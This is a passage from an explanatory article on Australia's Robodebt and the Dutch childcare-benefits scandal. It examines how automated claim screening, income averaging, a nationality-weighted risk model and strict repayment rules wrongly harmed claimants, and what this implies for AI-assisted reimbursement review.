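# Automated screening of citizen claims in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and the safety of AI-assisted reimbursement review

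## The two scandals and how claim screening works

Claim screening sorts claims or past payments, by rule or by score, to decide which ones an organisation will check, delay, refuse or reclaim. Tax offices, welfare agencies and health insurers all do it, mostly with software. The software marks a claim as suspect and, in many designs, an official or a clinician then decides what happens to it. Accurate software and a person who catches its remaining mistakes should protect honest claimants.

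Can a claim-screening procedure still do citizens serious wrong if the tool wrongly flags very few valid claims and a person makes every decision? This question now arises in AI-assisted review of reimbursement claims, where a reviewer uses a model's output as advice when approving or refusing a bill. Much of the evidence comes from two older welfare systems, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch controls on childcare benefit, which courts and public inquiries have since examined at length.

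### Robodebt and the childcare-benefits scandal

Robodebt is the popular name of an Australian scheme to recover overpaid social security benefits. The Department of Human Services devised it and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the 2022–23 public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The scheme estimated what people had earned each fortnight by averaging their annual income. *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, in the legal magazine LSJ, reports that more than 20,000 notices were going out every week by Christmas 2016. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019 the government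 stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

The Dutch scandal concerned childcare benefit, which helps parents pay for daycare. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, stopped their benefit and ordered them to repay all of it, sometimes over very small mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. For part of this period, officials used a risk model to help choose whom to check. The office's managers permanently shut it down in July 2020 because it did not meet European data-protection rules, according to a government letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publications site. The scandal brought down the Dutch government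 in 2021.

Neither country has finished paying compensation. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 claimants. The earlier settlement, for A$112 million, did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than three times the sum the scheme collected. The new compensation should reach claimants before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

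By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents in the Netherlands had applied for redress, and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The redress operation had by then cost about €6.9 billion of the €11.6 billion the government had made available, ministers told the lower house in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The government aims to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that it will probably miss that date, and that a year's delay would cost some €200 million. The state's liability may also be growing. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children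 of an affected parent. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the finance ministry a week later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### Why governments and insurers screen claims

There is a good case for screening claims, and neither scandal refutes it. Some improper payments come from fraud, but many involve no dishonesty. The Dutch system pays benefits as advances and settles the final amount afterwards, so a parent whose income rises during the year may have to return part of the money. An insurer can receive the same bill twice, or a bill for a service the policy does not cover. If nobody checks such claims, taxpayers or other policyholders fund the improper payments.

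Robodebt itself swept in some real overpayments. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 members of the class action had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, with no averaging involved. The judge thought their claims for compensation weak, since the income information behind those debts was accurate. Even the figure of 433,000 needs care. It counts people against whom the Commonwealth asserted debts without a proper legal basis, and some of them may have owed something. Averaging could not establish how much. (Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, spoke of more than 500,000 victims.)

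Agencies also lack the staff to check every claim by hand. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, says that calculating advances and final awards requires a stable, automated mass process. Staff handle whatever the process cannot, and in 2025 they worked through 250,000 calculations by hand and answered more than 2.3 million telephone calls. An agency therefore has to choose which claims to check, and choosing at random would direct most of the effort at people who have done nothing wrong. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, which tired officials may not do. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that automated systems have the potential to improve consistency, accuracy and transparency if governments use them well.

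These arguments justify looking for improper payments, but any given flag may still be wrong, and a saving counts only if the money was owed. The Commonwealth had to promise to refund all A$751 million it had collected on averaged debts, and the Royal Commission wrote of the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings. Alarm about fraud can also be exaggerated. In 2013 Dutch newspapers reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people into the country to register and claim benefits. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the press had hyped a far more nuanced situation, and that the furore helped push the tax office to treat people from abroad more harshly.

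### The path of a claim

A screened claim goes through up to five steps. The first is gathering data, which consists of what the claimant reported and any records other bodies hold. Second, a rule or model uses the data to flag the claim as suspect or as one the payer should not pay. Third, a human reviewer (an official, a clinician or a contractor's employee) examines the flagged claim. The fourth step is the decision to pay, refuse or demand money back, together with any recovery. Finally, the claimant may appeal. Any step can introduce an error, and each later step is a chance to correct it.

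| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | AI-assisted reimbursement review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Annual income from the tax office, set against the fortnightly income a person had reported | The parent's application, with nationality among the indicators | The bill, the patient's records and the payer's rules |
| Flag | Fixed arithmetic | Learned risk score | A model's advice on the claim |
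| Human review | Little; the recipient had to supply evidence against the debt | Officials assessed the selected applications by hand | A reviewer considers the claim with the advice at hand |
| Decision and recovery | A debt notice, then collection, in part by private agencies | An end to the benefit and a demand for full repayment | Payment, delay, refusal or a demand for repayment |
| Appeal | Tribunal rulings against averaging, which did not stop the scheme | Courts that long upheld full repayment | A request to the payer to reconsider |

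The three systems differ most in the middle of the path. In Robodebt, a mismatch between two sets of records was enough to start a demand for money. Unless the recipient supplied more information, the Commonwealth treated the averaged figure as the true one. Staff largely no longer reviewed cases, and the checking was left to the person who received the letter.

Dutch officials did review claims that software had selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes how the tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of applicants, with nationality as one factor. A second government letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, covering 2014 to 2019, examines which citizens officials assessed by hand after the model had selected them. The model does not explain the whole scandal, which began years earlier and had other causes in law and policy, but its history shows that having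 a human reviewer does not by itself protect valid claims. AI-assisted reimbursement review has the same basic arrangement, in which software picks out or comments on a claim and a person decides.

How much a review achieves depends a good deal on the time and evidence the reviewer has. The Dutch redress operation gives a rough measure of this, because it gave each parent a quick first check and later a full assessment, with more time, more records and more room for parents to give their own account. By the end of 2025, the full assessment had recognised about 14,740 victims whom the first check had not recognised, about a third of all the victims the state had recognised. The same organisation carried out both stages and had every reason to be careful.

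An appeal comes too late to make up for a poor review if the claimant has already lost the money, and a successful appeal may help nobody else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Australian tribunal members ruled against income averaging in many individual cases. The department kept using it until 2019. The Dutch redress operation has also been slow. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered it to decide within a set period 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases.

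### The basic terms, with one hundred claims

In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 100 claims, of which 80 are valid and 20 are invalid. The base rate, the share of all claims that are invalid, is therefore 20 percent. The insurer's tool flags 20 claims, 16 of them correctly because they are invalid. The other four are valid, so they are false positives.

The false-positive rate is the share of all valid claims that the tool flags: here 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. It is easy to confuse this with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. (The tool has also missed four invalid claims, which costs the insurer money but does the claimants no harm.)

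So far nobody has lost anything. A reviewer now checks the 20 flagged claims, catches one of the four mistaken flags and upholds the other three. Those three people suffer a wrongful denial, which means that after any human review, the payer refuses a valid claim or raises a debt the person does not owe. A more careful reviewer would have approved all four valid claims, while one who simply agreed with the tool would have refused them all. The false-positive rate is 5 percent in every case because it measures the tool's flags before human review.

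The number of claims also matters. With the same proportions, an insurer that handles a million claims would wrongly refuse 30,000 of them, so a rate that looks small can affect many people. The rate also doesn't measure how much each person loses, which could be the price of a prescription or a year's childcare money.

### What carries over from a scheme that was not AI

Robodebt was not AI, as Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning, insisted when the Royal Commission reported. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), he described the scheme as "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". It was a form of automated decision-making, a wider category that existed before AI and ranges from fixed formulas for calculating a payment to machine learning, as Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* explains. Robodebt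 is at the simple end of that range, and the Dutch risk model is further along it.

Van den Hengel's title implies that better technology would have helped. This is plausible up to a point, because a tool that estimated fortnightly earnings more accurately would have flagged fewer people who owed nothing. But much of the harm arose because recipients were not told how to contest a debt, private collectors pursued them, and the department ignored the tribunal. Greater accuracy would not have fixed these problems. We can therefore learn little from Australia's experience about how often a modern model errs. The lessons for reimbursement review concern the procedure around the tool: who has to prove what, who checks the flag, and what happens to the claimant in the meantime.

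The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, where government automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and published business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems for fairness and bias. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarised the report's message as being that there should have been a human in the loop. The Dutch case suggests that this is not enough, since officials there did assess the applications that the model selected.

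Robodebt is easier to study than a system built on a complex model, where it can be hard to tell why a particular claim was flagged. Its rule was simple arithmetic, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that this made its harms entirely predictable from the start.

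## How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Under Robodebt, the department divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. This is accurate for someone on a steady wage, but few people who claim benefits have one. When income varies, the calculation can produce a debt where none exists.

### From tax record to debt notice

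Under the income tests that Australian law has applied to many benefits since July 2010, the amount a person may receive for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so someone with irregular hours may be entitled to a different sum each time. Recipients therefore reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The tax office held less detailed records, which showed the pay employers had reported for each worker over the financial year (July to June).

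Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first class-action settlement, described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* how the system combined the two records. It divided the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with the earnings the person had declared. If this indicated an overpayment, the system automatically sent the person a letter. In the letter, the department told them that the tax office's information differed from theirs and that they had to confirm or update their income by a set date. Otherwise, the department would use the tax office's figure, which might leave them with a debt.

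A person who replied with payslips or bank statements might persuade the department to use their real earnings. If they did not reply in time, or their reply did not explain the gap, the system treated their earlier declarations as wrong and recalculated the benefit as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If the new amount was lower than what Centrelink had paid, the person received a second letter stating the sum owed and their right to seek a review.

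The matching of records was older than Robodebt. Before 2015 a mismatch gave compliance staff a reason to look further, and they could seek payslips from an employer before deciding whether anybody owed anything. The Royal Commission's account of what changed appears in King (2023), in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. Tax data became the primary source of information about earnings, and the department could raise a debt from it although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to go online to explain a discrepancy. On the department's side the aim was to reduce human involvement, and preferably to remove it. (The commission also found cases in which the department had matched the wrong people's records, an error that no later arithmetic could repair.)

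Once staff no longer made inquiries, the department could review far more people. It had previously examined about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each financial year. The automated process covered almost 900,000 people for 2010 to 2013, or about fifteen times as many a year if that period means three financial years. The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money overpaid in those years. If so, the added files mostly had less money to recover, and a smaller share of them probably involved real overpayments.

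The government nevertheless budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of them from Robodebt, which the budget papers called Employment Income Matching. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the second class-action settlement, quotes these figures from the commission's report.

### A worked example

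Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. They then stop work to study and receive a student benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Their employer reports earnings of A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

To see what follows we need a rule that links earnings to benefit. The real rules are more complicated, but a simple invented one will do. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$200 of earnings has no effect, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents until it reaches zero. For earnings between A$200 and A$1,200, then:

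benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 200)

With earnings of A$1,000 the reduction is half of 800, or A$400, and the benefit is A$100.

| Per fortnight, in A$ | Fortnights 1–13, working | Fortnights 14–26, studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit paid | 0 (none claimed) | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | 0 | 500 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 0 (none claimed) | 100 |
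| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 400 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | 0 | 5,200 |

The student correctly received A$6,500 in benefit but now appears to owe A$5,200. Averaging understates the student's earnings in the first half of the year and overstates them by the same amount in the second. These errors don't cancel out because the student claimed nothing while working, so the understated earnings produce no credit to offset the debt from the months of study.

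A person can appear to owe money even after claiming all year. Someone with the same earnings who was eligible throughout and reported every fortnight correctly would have received nothing in the 13 working fortnights and A$500 in each of the other 13, A$6,500 in total. On averaged earnings they would be due A$100 in all 26 fortnights, or A$2,600, so the apparent debt is A$3,900. This happens because the benefit cannot fall below zero. Earnings above A$1,200 in a fortnight do not reduce it further, but averaging spreads that money into other fortnights, where it does.

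Averaging causes smaller errors for some other earnings patterns. If fortnightly earnings alternate between A$400 and A$800, the correct benefit alternates between A$400 and A$200. Average earnings of A$600 give A$300 every fortnight, so the yearly total is the same, provided the calculation offsets underpaid fortnights against overpaid ones. If earnings alternate between zero and A$400, averaging makes it look as if Centrelink paid too little. Variable income alone therefore does not guarantee a false debt. The risk is greatest for people who move between work and benefits during the year, and for those who earn too much in some fortnights to receive any benefit.

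Deanna Amato's year closely resembled that of the student in the table. She worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year and then stopped to study, because the academic year begins in January or February, halfway through the financial year. She claimed Austudy, a benefit for older students, only after she stopped working. She told the Royal Commission that "it was really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year", according to evidence reproduced by Austaxpolicy, a website on tax and welfare policy. Amato took her debt to the Federal Court as a test case. In November 2019 the Commonwealth consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed that amount.

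### Two accurate records and a false conclusion

In the worked example, the employer correctly reported A$26,000 for the year, and the student correctly declared no earnings in the fortnights on benefit. The error was inferring fortnightly earnings from the annual total, since many patterns of earnings add up to A$26,000 and the total cannot show which one occurred.

The comparison also cannot distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one. Suppose a second person earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed the student benefit for the last 13 fortnights and declared no earnings. This person really was overpaid A$5,200. Their tax record shows A$26,000 and their declarations show zero, the same as the honest student's. Telling the two apart requires finding out when each earned the money, and Robodebt largely removed that inquiry.

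Employment dates would have helped in some cases. Murphy describes the system as spreading income over the relevant employment period, so an accurate end date in December would have kept the first student's wages out of the months of study. Accurate dates would not have helped someone who kept one casual job all year and worked long hours in some weeks and none in others. Employment dates also did not protect Amato, whose earnings the department spread over twelve months.

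The court's eventual declarations cover only decisions that relied on averaged tax data when the Commonwealth had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. A payslip showing a fixed salary might have justified the calculation. The Royal Commission asked how many recipients could have produced one.

### How few people had steady incomes

The commission engaged Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who had criticised income averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that officials could not possibly have used it. His *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) draws on records that the Department of Social Services supplied for the inquiry.

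The records cover the financial years 2010–11 to 2018–19 and five benefits: Newstart (then the main unemployment payment), Youth Allowance, Austudy, and the two forms of Parenting Payment. About 91 percent of the people whose discrepancies Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019 were on one of these benefits. Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients made up 75 percent of those affected, and between 20 and 40 percent of them had earnings while on the benefit.

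Whiteford then looked at how many people with income had a stable income across the whole year. The share was less than 3 percent among people on youth payments, around 5 percent for Newstart and Austudy, and between 5 and 10 percent for Parenting Payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 90 percent had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 percent had periods when it differed by over A$200.

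Many recipients were also on benefits for only part of the year, as in the worked example. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16. During the year, about 500,000 entered the system and 325,000 left it.

The department should have expected this, because official statistics for 2014 had shown that pay varied from one period to the next for about 53 percent of casual workers. Since 1980, governments had made more than 20 changes to social security law to promote part-time and casual work. One of these, the Income Bank, let students earn more in some periods without losing benefit. Robodebt treated the uneven earnings that these policies encouraged as a sign of overpayment.

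Whiteford's figures are strong evidence that the assumption behind averaging was false for almost everyone it was applied to, but they do not show how many of the debts were wrong, or by how much. Income can vary by A$200 without changing the total benefit for the year, as it did for the alternating earners above, and some people with variable incomes had also under-reported them. Finding the share of false debts would have required recalculating a sample of them from payslips.

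### Who had to prove what

A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Under Robodebt, the department only had to show a mismatch, which the recipient then had to explain. If the recipient did not reply, or the reply was inadequate, the department charged them the amount it had calculated by averaging. It thus accepted a missing answer in place of evidence, although people fail to answer official letters for many reasons unrelated to their earnings, such as losing the papers or not understanding what is at stake.

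Asking recipients was reasonable. They knew where and when they had worked, they already had a duty to report their earnings, and an agency with hundreds of thousands of discrepancies cannot easily telephone every employer. The harm came from choosing a default that cost recipients money when they did not answer. The department could instead have closed the file or sent it to an officer who could write to the employer, though it would then have failed to recover some real overpayments.

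The documents could also be very hard to find. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person who received a letter at the end of 2016 might have to document a casual job from six years earlier. Murphy found that people often had substantial difficulty producing payslips, bank statements or statements from former employers for periods years in the past. People with the most irregular work presumably had the most documents to find, and averaging was also least accurate for them.

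Murphy wrote that many recipients were vulnerable or marginalised and poorly equipped to understand the basis of a debt, let alone challenge it, while the Commonwealth had far more resources and information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the agency offer help in person and by telephone as well as online, and take account of people who move often, live in remote areas or have little experience with computers. It also recommended that staff record any circumstances that might affect a person's ability to respond.

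Replying did not always clear a person, and it should not have, because some of the letters had identified real overpayments. Beach describes people whose debts the department first averaged and later recalculated on another basis. Some turned out to owe less than the department had already taken from them, while others owed as much or more. Only the recalculation could show which overpayments were real.

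The Commonwealth relied on this point in court. In February 2020 it no longer disputed that averaged income gave it no legal basis for a debt. But it argued that it could keep the money from several of the people suing it, including Katherine Prygodicz, after whom the class action is named, because they had in fact been overpaid. A few months later it promised to refund everyone who had paid an averaged debt, so it never had to prove the overpayments.

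### Collection and its effects

A debt notice had consequences before any court examined it. If a person did not pay in time, the Commonwealth could take the money from their tax refund or bank account, deduct it from later benefits or start legal proceedings. It could also add a statutory penalty, and it used private debt collectors to pursue some people. AAP News reports that the department twice chased Prygodicz for more than A$14,000.

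In 2016, while the scheme was expanding, parliament repealed a six-year limit on proceedings to recover social security debts, so old debts did not lapse. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit and saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. It also recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while a person is disputing it, unless a law expressly permits this. For people living from one payment to the next, this pause may matter as much as an accurate calculation, because a refund two years later would not help them pay the current month's rent.

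Some people went without food, according to SBS News. In 2021, 680 members of the class action filed objections in the Federal Court to the first settlement. Murphy read accounts of financial hardship, serious anxiety and shame at being branded welfare cheats. Some people wrote that they had contemplated suicide. One mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after the Commonwealth demanded payment of a debt she said he did not owe. Community Legal Centres Australia records that the Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

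The objectors were about 0.1 percent of the class and chose to write, so their letters are not evidence of how common such suffering was. It is also hard to establish what part a debt played in any one death. Beach nonetheless accepted in 2026 that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt, and the settlement he approved allows claims by people close to those who died. The Royal Commission, as King quotes it, concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

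### Counting the people and the money

Published figures for the scheme vary widely, mostly because they count different groups.

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Almost 900,000 | Recipients whose payments for 2010–13 the automated process checked |
| About 648,000 | Members of the class action, including those whose debts rested on payslips or similar evidence |
| About 433,000 | People with debts based on averaged income |
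| About 394,000 | People who stood to receive money from the first settlement |
| About 381,000 | People from whom the Commonwealth collected money on averaged debts |
| About 125,000 | People registered for the second settlement |

The first settlement paid only people from whom the Commonwealth had collected money, yet it covered about 13,000 more people than the 381,000. This is probably because it also included people whose averaged debts officials had later recalculated and reduced.

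The A$1.763 billion in averaged debts comes to about A$4,070 for each of the 433,000 people. The Commonwealth collected A$751 million, or about A$1,970 from each person who paid. By the time of the first settlement, it had refunded A$707.9 million of this and promised the rest. More than A$1 billion in debts had never been paid, and the government reduced these to zero.

That matters for the total cost, which SBS News puts at more than A$2.4 billion. Adding the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts to the two settlements of A$112 million and A$548.5 million gives almost exactly that figure. If this is how it was calculated, a large part of the "cost" is money the government never had and was never owed. Refunds and settlements together come to at most A$1.41 billion. Neither total includes the cost of running the scheme or of finding and refunding the debts.

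Sources also disagree about when Robodebt ended. The government stopped using averaged income as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, but King dates the final closure to June 2020. Refunds began the following month.

### The two settlements

The parties reached the first settlement in November 2020, on the opening day of the trial, and the court approved it in June 2021, so sources may give either year. The Commonwealth paid A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. It was already refunding the money it had taken, so the settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without it. Each person's share was based on simple interest on the amount taken, for as long as the Commonwealth had held it. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the average was roughly A$260 a person, but Aidone, writing for SBS News, cites government data showing that about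 45 percent of recipients received under A$100.

Murphy considered this a very favourable result on the evidence he had. He thought the claims for distress were weak and saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, including legal advice against averaging. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 approval, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The Commonwealth settled again in 2025, before the appeal was heard.

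Beach set aside the earlier approval on 23 June 2026 and approved the new agreement, under which people keep what they received the first time. The agreement is worth up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The compensation fund also has to cover some smaller sums and a A$35 million commission for Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the appeal, leaving about A$440 million for claimants. That amount could change because Omni Bridgeway is challenging the decision to halve the A$71 million it had sought (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

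Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who paid an averaged debt can generally take A$1,750 without evidence of loss. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the Commonwealth had collected, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some harm. An individual assessment takes longer and requires evidence, but it can bring far more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People whose debts never involved averaging receive nothing.

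Unlike the first settlement, this one pays only people who registered. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that class members would lose any claim to compensation unless they registered by 6 March 2026. About 116,000 did so. The court later admitted people who had registered by mid-May, along with 531 who had earlier left the class action, which largely explains the figure of 125,000 in news reports. Even if all of them had averaged debts, they would be fewer than a third of the people who did. One objector pointed out that vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they had to register. The department's original letters also left people who did not respond worse off.

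Parliament has since exempted the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' payments, so they do not reduce anyone's benefits. The law received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Under the estimate before the court, all the fixed payments would be made by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. Both dates are later than the end-of-2026 date that AAP News reported.

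## How the Dutch tax authority scored parents and reclaimed their benefits

Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered daycare for parents who work or study. It began in 2005 under the tax authority. Families with the lowest incomes can get back up to 96 percent of their costs, and those with the highest incomes can get back a third. Because the authority pays in advance, a mistake in an application can turn into a debt.

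Robodebt used a single calculation to identify a supposed overpayment and calculate its size. The Dutch tax authority did this in two steps. It chose which parents to check based on a risk model or an official's suspicion, then applied a strict repayment rule to determine how much they owed.

### How the risk model selected applications

The tax authority adopted the risk classification model in 2013 and used it on new applications and renewals. Amnesty International's description of how the model worked relies mainly on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The developers compared past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct with others it had classed as incorrect. The model had several dozen weighted indicators. An application received one or more points for each indicator it met, and the total was its risk score. A new application scored higher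 the more it resembled those that officials had classed as incorrect.

The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. The official could label an application as fraudulent but wasn't told why it had scored so highly. The official therefore had to search the whole file for something wrong, when knowing the reason, such as an unusual number of daycare hours, would have allowed them to check that detail directly.

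One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty in 2021 that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that the indicator still separates people by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike. Amnesty's argument is stronger, since two applications that differed only on this indicator would have received different scores. A benefit system can have a valid reason to consider nationality, because a foreign parent must be living in the country legally to qualify, but an official can check that for each person. The model instead raised a parent's score because of how the authority had classed other people's applications.

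The authority suspended a parent's payments as soon as the model selected the application, so a parent whose application was correct could lose months of benefit while waiting for an official to confirm it. In the example of the hundred insurance claims, by contrast, a mistaken flag did no harm until a reviewer upheld it.

### How earlier checks could shape later scores

The model included a self-learning algorithm, which could adjust how it worked based on new results without a programmer specifying the change. This can create a feedback loop, because an authority mostly finds errors where it looks for them.

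Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10 percent of the applications in each group contain an error. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and 50 from the second. They find every error in the applications they check, so they record 40 errors in the first group and five in the second. If the developers treat all unchecked applications as correct, the first group appears to have an error rate of 4 percent and the second 0.5 percent. A model trained on these records gives the first group higher scores. Officials then check more of its applications, and the difference in recorded errors grows.

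The feedback loop depends on how the developers use the records. If they leave out unchecked applications and count errors per check, both groups in the example have an error rate of 10 percent. Amnesty's description does not make clear which method the authority used. Errors per check can also mislead if officials examine one group more strictly than another, or class an application as incorrect because the parent did not answer a letter. The model then reproduces the officials' mistakes. Feedback is a plausible result of the design, but Amnesty did not measure how the scores changed over time, and nobody has shown how large the effect was.

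### Group investigations and unanswered letters

Parents could also come under suspicion without any risk score. From 2013 a tax-authority team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) investigated childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of helping clients commit fraud. If the team distrusted an agency, the agency's clients could lose their benefit as a group and then have to prove individually that they were entitled to it. The best-known case involved a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 of the agency's client families disproportionately harshly.

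Officials also selected people by nationality. After a warning about possible fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. In such cases staff searched the database for applicants' nationalities, received the results in a spreadsheet and checked how "homogeneous" the group was, none of which required a learning algorithm. They reasoned that family ties or a shared nationality might point to organised abuse. Amnesty also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

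Other parents lost their benefit after the authority wrote to large numbers of people asking for evidence. If it recorded no reply, it could set the benefit to zero, much as Australia's department used averaged income when a recipient did not answer.

The published figures do not divide victims by these routes. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of redress, explains how assessors decide whether the authority was biased against an individual parent. They look for any of five things:

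- the authority stopped the benefit without assessing the parent individually
- it demanded too wide a range of documents
- it carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation
- it noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it
- it refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity

All five concern what officials did with a file, and an assessor can establish any of them without knowing whether the model selected the parent. Several may apply to one person. The Eindhoven families are known to have come under suspicion through their agency, but the published record doesn't show how most recognised victims did.

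### How a small fault became a large debt

Parents had to pay the part of the daycare bill that the benefit did not cover. If they paid their share late or only in part, or if a signature was missing from the daycare contract, the authority could reclaim all the benefit they had received and stop future payments. Courts accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years.

Suppose two families each have daycare costs of €12,000 a year. The low-income family receives the maximum benefit of 96 percent of its costs, while the high-income family receives 33.3 percent. Each fails to pay €300 of its own contribution.

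| For one year, in € | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Daycare costs | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Benefit received | 11,520 | 3,996 |
| Own contribution due | 480 | 8,004 |
| Contribution not paid | 300 | 300 |
| Debt if the authority leaves out only the unpaid €300 of costs | 288 | 100 |
| Debt if it reclaims everything | 11,520 | 3,996 |

A proportional rule would disregard the €300 that the low-income family did not pay and award 96 percent of the remaining €11,700, which is €11,232. By that measure, the family received €288 too much. The all-or-nothing rule makes the family repay 40 times that amount. The poorer family must also repay almost three times as much as the richer one for the same lapse, because it had received more benefit. If the authority finds the same lapse in three successive years, the poorer family owes €34,560.

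The required contribution was meant to give parents some reason to object if an agency charged for care that never took place. An unpaid contribution might be a sign of such a scheme, but it might equally mean that a parent ran short of money one month. The tax authority demanded full repayment in either case.

The rule also limits what a more accurate model could have achieved. The model looked for incorrect applications, including those with honest mistakes, so the tax authority called its use "supervision", although Amnesty considers it a form of fraud detection. If the model flags the low-income family, that is not a false positive, because €300 really is missing. Even a model with no false positives would therefore not have helped this family, which may still lose its home over a debt of which all but €288 results from the repayment rule.

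The authority had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to show that the money it recovered from alleged fraudsters covered the cost of its fraud detection. A check that recovers €11,520 contributes far more to that target than one that recovers €288. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusation was right.

### Intent, gross negligence and the fraud register

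An official who reviewed a selected application could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. The authority often added a second label, "intent or gross negligence", without investigating the parent's intentions. It did this by default to parents labelled as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in benefit in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total.

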